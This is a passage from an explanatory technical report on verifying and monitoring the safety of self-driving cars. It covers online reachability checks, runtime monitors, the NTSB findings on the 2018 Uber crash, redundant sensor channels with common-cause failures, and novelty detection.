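If the system can return control to the planner, it could keep switching back and forth and never finish the manoeuvre. Eberhart and colleagues require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away. To prove that the manoeuvre ends, they also limit the number of switches or the time during which the system may switch back.

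### Checking each trajectory on the road

The RSS formulas describe a few standard relationships, such as one car following another, but real streets also have bends, merges and parked vans. *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification*, which describes a project of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with Ford, explains that nobody can verify a car against its surroundings before it is sold, because those surroundings are not yet known. The alternative is online verification, in which the car checks each trajectory just before driving it.

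The check uses reachable sets, as in the previous section, but for other road users rather than a controller's own errors. Suppose a car ahead travels at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². It will be between 16 and 21 metres further on after one second, and between 24 and 44 metres after two. The checker computes such a set for every road user at every moment and compares it with the space that the self-driving car would occupy. If that space never overlaps any of the sets, no permitted behaviour of the other road users can lead to a collision.

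The sets grow quickly, from 5 metres to 20 in this example. If the checker looked ten seconds ahead, the sets would cover the whole road and it would reject every trajectory. It therefore verifies only a short piece of the planner's trajectory, followed by a fail-safe trajectory, which typically brakes to a standstill in a safe place. While the car drives the short piece, the planner proposes the next one and the checker looks for a new fail-safe trajectory to follow it. If the checker finds one in time, the car drives the next piece. Otherwise, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has. Pek, Koschi and Althoff present this method in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* as an addition to existing planners. It allows for measurement errors and for disturbances to the car's own motion.

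Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated the reachability check in test drives of an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended the approach to urban traffic. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. They tested the method on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. Even with a planner that ignored other road users, the car executed only safe trajectories. This is a demanding test of the checker, although a car with such a planner would spend much of its time in fallback.

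Pek and Althoff, in another paper on fail-safe planning, list the weaknesses of earlier online methods. Many were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per check. They also couldn't guarantee safety beyond a limited time, and many offered no alternative when a trajectory failed. A fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe standstill deals with the last two problems. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, addresses speed by starting with a coarse check and refining it if there is time. The coarse check uses sets that are too large, never too small, so stopping early can make the checker reject a safe trajectory but not accept an unsafe one.

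Online verification helps most with new combinations of familiar things. Nobody needs to foresee a van, a cyclist and a bend together, because the checker computes the sets for whatever arrangement the car encounters. But it still needs a list of the road users present and a limit on what each can do.

### Does the car move as the proof assumes?

A proof by induction also relies on equations for how the car itself moves. ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, turns such a proof into runtime monitors. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* describes it for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. A *controller monitor* checks the decision and permits the car to accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards, even with the worst disturbance the proof allows. A *model monitor* checks the result by comparing the car's measured movement with the equations.

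Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second, with a permitted disturbance of 0.5 m/s² either way. Its speed should then be between 9.55 and 9.65 m/s. If the car measures 9.9 m/s, the model monitor raises an alarm. The road may be icy, and the proof no longer applies. The monitor can detect this only after the car has started to brake, when it may already need more grip than it has.

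Fulton and Platzer also use the monitors during reinforcement learning. While the equations fit, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits, so its choices can't lead to a collision. When the equations don't fit, the restriction is no longer justified, and the algorithm lets the learner choose any action. An added reward encourages it to return to conditions that the equations describe. In experiments this worked quickly, but Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that safety is no longer guaranteed unless something limits how far reality can depart from the model.

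*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applies the same idea to Autoware's controller, which is used on real vehicles and carries out the planner's trajectory. The controller is conventional rather than learned, but it matters here because a checker's approval of a trajectory achieves little if the car then drives a different one.

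Ishii proved two properties of a simplified model in KeYmaera X. The car stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next target point, and if it reaches the point, its speed is within a set range. In addition, some permitted sequence of commands always brings it there. Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in each of two simulators, and checked whether Autoware's behaviour met the model's assumptions. This table gives the results for thousands of short stretches of driving, with a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed:

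| Outcome | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Model's starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Assumptions held, car reached its target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Assumptions held, car missed its target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Assumptions failed, car reached its target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Assumptions failed, car missed its target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The car reached its target in every stretch where it passed the monitor's checks. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that some permitted commands reach the target, not that Autoware will choose them. Most alarms were also justified, since the car usually missed its target when an assumption failed. But when Ishii widened the speed tolerance to 3.2 m/s, most alarms in both simulators came from stretches in which the car reached its target anyway.

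The proof applied to only about four fifths of the driving. In 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one, planning or control failed and left no data to analyse. The monitor also ran only on recordings, although Ishii considers it light enough to run in a moving car. The proof covers reaching a target point but not avoiding a collision.

### When the checker receives the wrong picture

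A checker with no bugs can still approve a path that leads to a collision if it gets its information about the road from the same perception system as the planner. If that system misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path through the pedestrian's position, and the checker will have no data showing that the path is unsafe.

One response is to set a limit on how wrong perception may be and prove safety for every error within it. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates the idea with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the speed limit. The group has used perception contracts to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft.

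In the car-following example, a contract might state that perception measures the gap to within 1 metre and the front car's speed to within 1 m/s. If perception reports 20 m/s, the front car might be travelling at 19, and the gap might be a metre shorter than reported. To allow for both errors, the checker must require a measured gap of 43.8 metres instead of 40.4. At a measured gap of 42 metres, it would reject even a proposal to hold speed, and the car would have to drop back.

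The proof shows that the car is safe if the contract holds, but Mitra's group can show only statistically that a neural network keeps to the contract. If a network stays within the limits for 99.9% of images and processes ten images a second, it breaks the contract about 36 times an hour. Because consecutive images are similar, these errors may well occur several in a row.

Contracts of this kind also suit measurable errors, such as a car's position being wrong by a metre, better than missed objects. If perception misses a cable across the road, it reports no position whose error could be measured. An engineer could write a contract that perception never misses an obstacle above a certain size, but would then need evidence that it holds in conditions nobody has sampled. Novelty detectors, which try to recognise unfamiliar inputs, address part of this problem.

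### Needless braking and the Uber crash

A checker that reacts to every possible danger will also react to many that aren't there. If it runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car will brake for nothing about once every 28 hours of driving. This annoys passengers and can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close, so engineers are tempted to make the checker wait for confirmation before acting.

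Uber's test cars did this in 2018. On 18 March, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* summarises the case, and its full report reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

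| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected an unknown object, which the system assumed would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification changed several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her |
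| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber called the delay "action suppression" and, according to the NTSB, introduced it because of concerns about false alarms. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system verified the danger and searched for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over but received no alert when the delay began. After that, the system was designed to brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

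The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at a full 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced this to about 18 mph. But the system's other limit meant that the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, so removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 35 mph.

The system had already lost more time before it detected the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Uber had not designed the system to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. A checker that used the same predictions would have found no conflict until 1.5 seconds before the impact. A checker that used reachable sets could have detected the danger earlier,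 but only if the sets allowed for someone crossing there. Arizona law required her to use a crosswalk or yield to vehicles, so a set limited to lawful behaviour might have excluded her path.

The car did have a separate emergency braking system, installed by Volvo at the factory, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's command took priority. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done worse on the road. An independent checker can help only if the designers have decided what happens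 when it disagrees with the planner.

The crash also had human and organisational causes. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) quotes the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber's risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid the impact.

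A safety proof can allow for a confirmation delay, but the car has to leave room for it beforehand. Uber's system began its delay when the car no longer had enough room for one. In the car-following example, adding a second to the response time raises the required gap from 40.4 to 73.4 metres. A designer who wants fewer false alarms can therefore accept larger gaps, improve the sensors or give up part of the guarantee.

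### When no safe fallback exists

The induction starts with a car that has a safe fallback, but other people can take that fallback away. Suppose a driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s. The car behind needs a gap of 40.4 metres, so it no longer has a guaranteed way to avoid a collision. If the other driver holds their speed, braking at 4 m/s² makes the gap safe again in about a second. If the other driver brakes hard immediately, a car that brakes at only 4 m/s² will hit them. Under RSS, the driver who cut in is to blame, but the proof doesn't guarantee the safety of the people in either car during that second.

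Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel can also be highly risky. They want the fallback to be able to reach the side of the road as well as make an emergency stop. To reach the roadside, it has to perceive its surroundings, analyse the situation and plan a path, which makes it a second, limited self-driving system.

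The fallback is then harder to verify. Törngren and colleagues simplify it by requiring it only to bring the car to a safe state within a limited time, not to complete the journey. They favour predictable algorithms based on explicit models over learned ones. If the fallback fails, they require the main system to take the car to a safe state, because a car without a fallback shouldn't carry on driving normally.

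A car can sometimes avoid the problem by not entering places where it has no safe fallback. For example, it can wait before a level crossing until there is room on the other side, because stopping on the rails would not be a safe fallback. The induction covers this case if someone has listed the rails in the checker as an unsafe place to stop.

### AI-written proofs of the checker's code

Even a small verified program has been expensive because experts had to write the proofs by hand, but this is changing quickly. The AI company Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what a processor runs. During the work,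 Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

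This is itself a doer/checker design, and it works better for proofs than for driving. A proof checker reads the entire proof directly, without relying on sensors. If it rejects a proof, the next attempt can wait, but a car travelling at 20 m/s needs a safe alternative as soon as its checker rejects a plan.

A driving checker's code is a good candidate for this kind of proof because it is short compared with a planner's and its formulas are explicit. An AI system could prove that the code never crashes, computes the required distance correctly and always passes control to the fallback when the gap is too small. Strauss and Mitsch proved similar properties for a simple RSS controller, but with more labor. If proofs took less work, engineers could also verify the code again after each change and verify more elaborate fallbacks.

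But specifying the property that Claude proved took little knowledge of what each library is for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system. Within those limits, they show that the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own built-in checks. Practically everyone agrees that software should behave this way, but there is no comparable agreement on when a car may pull out in front of another, or how fast it should pass a parked van.

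Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes getting the specification, the model and the assumptions right. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe that expertise is still necessary, but the RSS formula supports their argument. An AI system could prove that a checker computes the formula correctly, but the checker would still have the flaw that Koopman and colleagues found when the rear car has better brakes, and would let such a car drive one metre behind an old lorry.

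## How much do redundant channels help if they can fail together?

A checker that relies on the planner's sensors misses whatever those sensors miss. Engineers therefore often give a car several channels, sets of components that can each do the same job. If two channels each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are unrelated, both fail only once in a million cases. But if fog tends to make both fail, the second channel helps much less. When one cause makes several channels fail together, it is called a common-cause failure, and the value of redundancy depends largely on how often these failures occur.

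### Spare computers, fused sensors and separate channels

The simplest form of redundancy is backup hardware, such as a second computer that takes over if the first one breaks. Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared arrangements of up to three sensors and four processors. Systems with one control unit were more reliable in their comparison, but systems with several units better withstand failures with a common cause because the units can differ from one another. Backup hardware does not help with programming errors because copies of the same software all contain the same faults (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Synergistic Redundancy*).

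Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, radar and lidar into one picture of the road. The sensors complement each other, since radar may detect an object that the camera misses. But the car still has only one picture, which may depend on all the sensors working. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (Weast, 2020) gives two examples of sensor problems, mud on a camera lens and metal plates on the road that confuse the radar.

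Mobileye instead builds two channels that each form their own picture of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything that matters for driving. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) says the company ran a separate fleet of test cars on each channel to show that either could drive alone. Shashua compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

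### Why a path has no majority

A car with separate channels needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. Suppose three sensors each report whether a pedestrian is ahead. If the car brakes whenever any one of them reports a pedestrian, it rarely misses anyone, but unnecessary braking roughly triples, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) notes. If the car brakes only when all three agree, a single failed sensor can make it hit someone. Two-out-of-three voting avoids both problems because one faulty sensor can't trigger or prevent braking on its own.

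If each sensor is wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong when exactly two sensors are wrong or when all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

For e = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million.

Two channels can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Detecting the disagreement is enough for some systems because they have a safe default. The Airbus A310 runs two separately written programs for its wing flaps and slats, and disconnects the system if they disagree, because the aircraft can fly and land without it. A Swedish railway system responds to a disagreement by turning the signals red, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe default.

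Voting also requires answers that can match. Suppose there is a box in the road. One planner proposes passing it on the left, another on the right, and a third proposes stopping. All three plans may be safe, but none has a majority, and averaging the first two would send the car into the box. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give a similar example in which three systems each estimate where the lane is, so there is no yes-or-no answer to vote on.

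### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye's solution gives the three systems different jobs. The Primary produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and the Guardian checks whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses the answer from the third system, the Fallback. This design resembles the checkers in the previous section, except that any of the three systems may be a neural network with its own failure rate.

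Suppose each part fails independently with probability e. A failed Guardian accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. There are four cases:

| Primary | Guardian | The car uses | Probability that the car's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | Primary | 0 |
| right | wrong | Fallback | (1 − e) · e · e |
| wrong | right | Fallback | e · (1 − e) · e |
| wrong | wrong | Primary | e · e |

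The total is e² + 2e²(1 − e) = 3e² − 2e³, the same as for majority voting. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state only that the failure rate is proportional to e², without giving a proof, but this calculation supports their claim. The Primary and the Fallback don't have to agree, so the method works for paths as well as for yes-or-no questions.

The Guardian may make one kind of error more often than the other. If it accepts one bad answer in 1,000 but rejects one good answer in 100, the overall failure rate rises from 3 to about 12 in a million, because the car relies on the Fallback more often.

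A common cause does far more damage. Suppose a tenth of each part's failures come from low sun, which makes the Primary and the Fallback lose the lane and the Guardian accept the wrong answer. All three then fail together with probability 0.0001. The remaining failures, with probability 0.0009 for each part, add only about 3 × 0.0009², or 2.4 in a million. The total is about 1 in 10,000. Smaller shares matter too:

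| Share of each part's failures that has one common cause | System failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 13 |
| 10% | 102 |

In the last row, making the unshared failures ten times rarer would reduce the total only from 102 to 100. To reduce it much further, engineers would have to deal with the low sun.

### Less testing, if the channels are independent

Separate channels could also make testing feasible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for less than one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or recordings from 3.3 million cars for a year. They calculate that if the systems are independent, about 100,000 examples for each would be enough.

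In Weast's version of the argument, each of two channels fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. By Weast's figures, a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, so the car would be about 2,000 times safer. A fleet of 100 cars could test one channel in a few months, which matters because each software update requires new tests.

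Using an hour as the unit is cautious if failures last only seconds, since two brief failures in the same hour would seldom overlap. But Weast's calculation also assumes that the channels fail independently, which could make its estimate too low. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both channels, they fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the calculation suggests. Testing the channels separately would almost certainly miss this, because each would still fail about once in 10,000 hours.

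### BMW's three sensors

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) work through a similar example and then examine its weak point. They describe the methods behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They chose their examples for clarity and warn that the numbers are not always realistic.

In the example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Having no misses in 1,000 encounters doesn't show that a sensor never fails, so Werling and colleagues estimate each failure rate as

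(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. Without looking at the sensors separately, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row to get the same estimate.

Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis because sensors of different types can still share weaknesses. Radar and lidar software, for example, both sometimes have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Dependence also extends beyond the sensors. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and lengthens its stopping distance. On a slippery road, a steering fault may require an emergency stop just when the brakes work poorly.

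Sensors can even fail independently within each kind of weather and still tend to fail together overall. Suppose 1% of pedestrian encounters happen in heavy spray, where each of three sensors independently misses one pedestrian in ten, and the sensors never miss anyone at other times. Each sensor's overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. In spray, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 2.8% of encounters. This happens in about 1 in 3,600 of all encounters, more than 90 times the rate that the voting formula gives for e = 0.001. A test with 1,000 encounters would still have about a three-in-four chance of including none where two or more sensors missed the pedestrian.

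BMW's method therefore estimates sensor performance separately for different hazardous scenarios. Engineers look for conditions that affect the sensors and re-enact rare situations on a test track. They model the results as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend directly on which others, with a probability distribution for each one. They include even a weak influence if it affects several sensors. The method helps with causes that someone has thought of, such as spray. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of any remaining dependence is hard to estimate, because failures are rare and joint failures are even rarer.

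Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, also assume independence when they calculate how often perception errors lead to collisions. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the chance that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. They can do this separately for different speeds and types of road, which removes some of the dependence. But if bad weather makes both the errors and these situations more likely, and they don't separate the data by weather, the calculation will underestimate collisions.

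### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) had already tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same requirements, and the system takes the majority answer. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

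Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The programmers had made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. People tend to make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

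Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs fail together on about 37 tests in a million, while an average single program fails on about 700. Voting would therefore have reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one test in a million, so the independence formula overstates the reduction by a factor of more than 30.

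The experiment involved only one problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

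The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that N-version programming is relevant again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. But versions written by the same model may well share the same errors, so they are not necessarily independent.

### A channel that may be perfect

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence between channels at the very low failure rates required for life-critical software. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published an argument that avoids part of this problem when one of two channels is simple enough that it may be free of faults.

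Suppose a complex channel fails in 1 case in 1,000. A simple, formally verified channel backs it up, and the system fails only if both channels fail. Engineers can't be certain that the proof of the simple channel is right, so they put the probability that it contains any fault at 1 in 100. The simple channel can fail only if it contains a fault. The probability of a system failure is therefore at most

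0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying is easier to justify here than with two failure rates, because two unreliable channels may both be more likely to fail on the same difficult cases. Whether the simple channel contains a fault does not vary from case to case. The bound also allows for the worst possibility, that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

Doubts about the two estimates can still be linked. If both teams misread the same requirement, the complex channel may fail more often than 1 in 1,000, and the simple channel is also more likely to be faulty. Littlewood and Rushby recognise that engineers have to allow for this link.

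For a car, the argument suits a checker's code better than a complete channel. The code that computes an RSS distance might be free of faults, but any channel that depends on a camera or radar will sometimes miss things. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which pairs a learned layer with a verifiable safety layer, assumes that the safety layer never fails within the conditions for which engineers have verified it. It proves that the safety layer can also use some of the learned layer's results, such as lane detection, without weakening its guarantee, provided that lane detection fails independently of the function that the safety layer protects. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens could make them fail together.

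### Do neural networks make the same mistakes?

Neural networks might seem more varied than human programmers, since their developers can change the design, the training data and the random starting weights. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* They measured the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with probability e and the correlation is ρ, both fail with probability

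e² + ρ · e(1 − e)

The second term soon dominates. For e = 0.001:

| Correlation between errors | Both fail, per million cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.6 | 600 |

Two networks trained on the same data had a correlation of 0.71 when classifying handwritten letters and about 0.73 for small photographs. Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference, but using separate training data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs. When the networks were most confident, they shared nearly all their errors, although mislabelled images might explain some of this. A rule that trusts two channels because both are confident would therefore miss many shared errors.

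The researchers then trained networks to make different mistakes. With a strong enough incentive, the correlation for letters fell below 0.3, but accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A milder incentive improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25. At least one of the five networks was right for 97% of the digits. Independent errors would have raised this to almost 100%.

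Gottschalk and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They used small networks and simple images, and the networks failed much more often than a car's perception system should. Cameras and lidar differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may be less correlated. But Mobileye's testing argument works in full only if the correlation is extremely low.

Their estimate of the testing required shows how low the correlation between channels must be. On their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that perception is much safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would reduce this to about 52 million, but with a correlation of just 0.01, it would be about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as many images as testing the whole system directly, because joint failures are as rare as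 system failures.

Simulations of complete driving systems show the same weakness. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), two-channel designs had more collisions when a fault affected both channels' perception of the road. Adding a third channel helped the car keep driving, even though that channel had its own limitations.

### Does end-to-end training waste a sensor?

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue that a single network trained on all the sensors may not learn to use them all. They support this with a theorem about an artificial example. The correct answer y is +1 or −1, say "brake" or "don't brake". The radar and the lidar each report y directly but are wrong with a small probability ε. The camera is right equally often, but its answer is harder to read because it is the product of three numbers, x₃, x₄ and x₅, each of which is +1 or −1 and useless on its own.

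Suppose the correct answer is +1, the radar reports +1, and the lidar wrongly reports −1. The camera's numbers are −1, +1 and −1, and their product is +1, so the majority is right. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate is proportional to ε².

A single network trained on all five numbers quickly learns to copy the radar or the lidar, and is then wrong only with probability ε. Combining the two cannot lower this error rate, because the network has to guess when they disagree. To improve, it has to learn the camera's product, but only a small share of the training examples now provide a training signal for this. By the theorem, standard training stays at an error rate of ε for a time of about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera's task alone. If ε is 0.001, that is about a thousand times as long.

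The mechanism is plausible and resembles ChauffeurNet's shortcut of using the car's recent motion to decide when to stop. But the slides give the theorem without a proof, and its implications for real cars are limited. In the example, the camera's evidence is worthless until the network has all three numbers, whereas a real camera image gives useful partial evidence, such as a dark shape ahead that suggests an obstacle. The theorem also predicts a delay rather than a permanent failure. Developers of end-to-end models can shorten that delay by training the camera part separately first, or by hiding the radar and lidar data in some examples so that the network has to use the camera.

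The example also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, which may not be true of real sensors, and it leaves out the main advantage of fusion. In the rain, a camera and a radar may each pick up only faint evidence of a cyclist. A network that receives both signals can combine that evidence, but two separate channels may each decide that nobody is there, and a vote between them would not correct the mistake. Mobileye sells a system with separate channels and presents this theorem as a reason to prefer its system to end-to-end rivals. Deciding between the designs would require comparing them on real driving data, with the same sensors and the same amount of training.

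### When every channel has the same wrong idea

Even if perfectly independent sensors give the car a correct picture of the road, it can still make a bad decision. In Mobileye's 2020 design, both channels pass their pictures through the same RSS rules. If those rules assume that the car can brake at 4 m/s² on a bend where it can manage only 2 m/s², the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel will both classify the same unsafe gap as safe. Oboril and colleagues leave planning errors out of their failure model because, they argue, a framework such as RSS can deal with them. Their estimate therefore covers collisions caused by perception errors but not those caused by a wrong rule or assumption in RSS.

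This omission could matter a great deal. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car that meets hazards at intersections. In one set of experiments, the failure rate of the driving policy, which includes the safety monitors, had by far the largest effect on accidents. Perception rarely fails in the model, so the policy receives correct and timely information about most hazards, and the outcome then depends on how it responds. The result depends on the failure rates chosen for the model, but it shows why adding sensors can stop reducing accidents.

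Learned planners can learn the same bad driving behavior from their training data. Three networks trained on drivers who roll through stop signs may all propose a rolling stop, and a majority vote would approve it. A Guardian trained on the same drivers would probably accept it too. Different sensors wouldn't help, because each network could already detect the sign.

Engineers can vary the specification as well as the software. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent, which exposed faults before anyone wrote the programs. For a car, two teams could separately write formal rules for when it may cross a solid line to pass a stopped van, and software could search for situations in which the two sets of rules give different results. But if neither team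 thinks of a cable hanging from the van, the road will count as clear under both sets of rules.

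## Can a car recognise, while driving, that a situation is new to it?

If no rule covers the cable hanging from the van, the car might still avoid it by detecting that the scene is unusual and slowing down. This requires a runtime monitor that recognises inputs unlike the model's training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers have tried several signals for this, and a thin cable is a hard case for most of them.

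### Distance from the training data

The most direct method measures how far the current scene is from the training scenes. Comparing pixels works badly, since two photographs of the same street can differ in every pixel. Engineers instead use features, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from an image. They record the features of the training scenes, fit a probability distribution to them, and then score each new scene by how improbable its features are. If the features are independent and each follows a bell curve, the score is, apart from a constant,

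novelty = ½ · Σ ((x − μ) / σ)²

where x is a feature's current value, μ its average in training and σ its usual spread. A feature one spread away from its average adds 0.5 to the score, and a feature five spreads away adds 12.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Heavy snow shifts many features at once, so it gets a high score. A cable covers few pixels and may hardly change the score, especially if the monitor averages each feature over the whole image.

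### Disagreement and reconstruction error

A car can also check for new situations by running several networks side by side and measuring how much their outputs differ. Suppose five planners, trained from different starting weights, approach the double-parked van and propose moving 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6 metres sideways. The spread (standard deviation) is about 6 centimetres. In a strange scene they might propose 0, 1.5, −0.4, 2.1 and 0.3 metres, a spread of almost a metre. Training forces the networks to agree on familiar scenes but not on unfamiliar ones, so a large spread suggests that the scene is new.

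Planners can also disagree harmlessly, as when a box in the road can be passed safely on either side. Gottschalk and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data tend to share their errors, so planners can agree on a wrong plan. For example, five planners that have never encountered a cable may all propose driving through one.

A third signal uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor averages the error over all the pixels, which again hides small objects. A cable covering 200 pixels takes up 0.16% of a 448 by 280 pixel image. Even if the error there is 100 times as large as elsewhere, the average rises by only about 16%.

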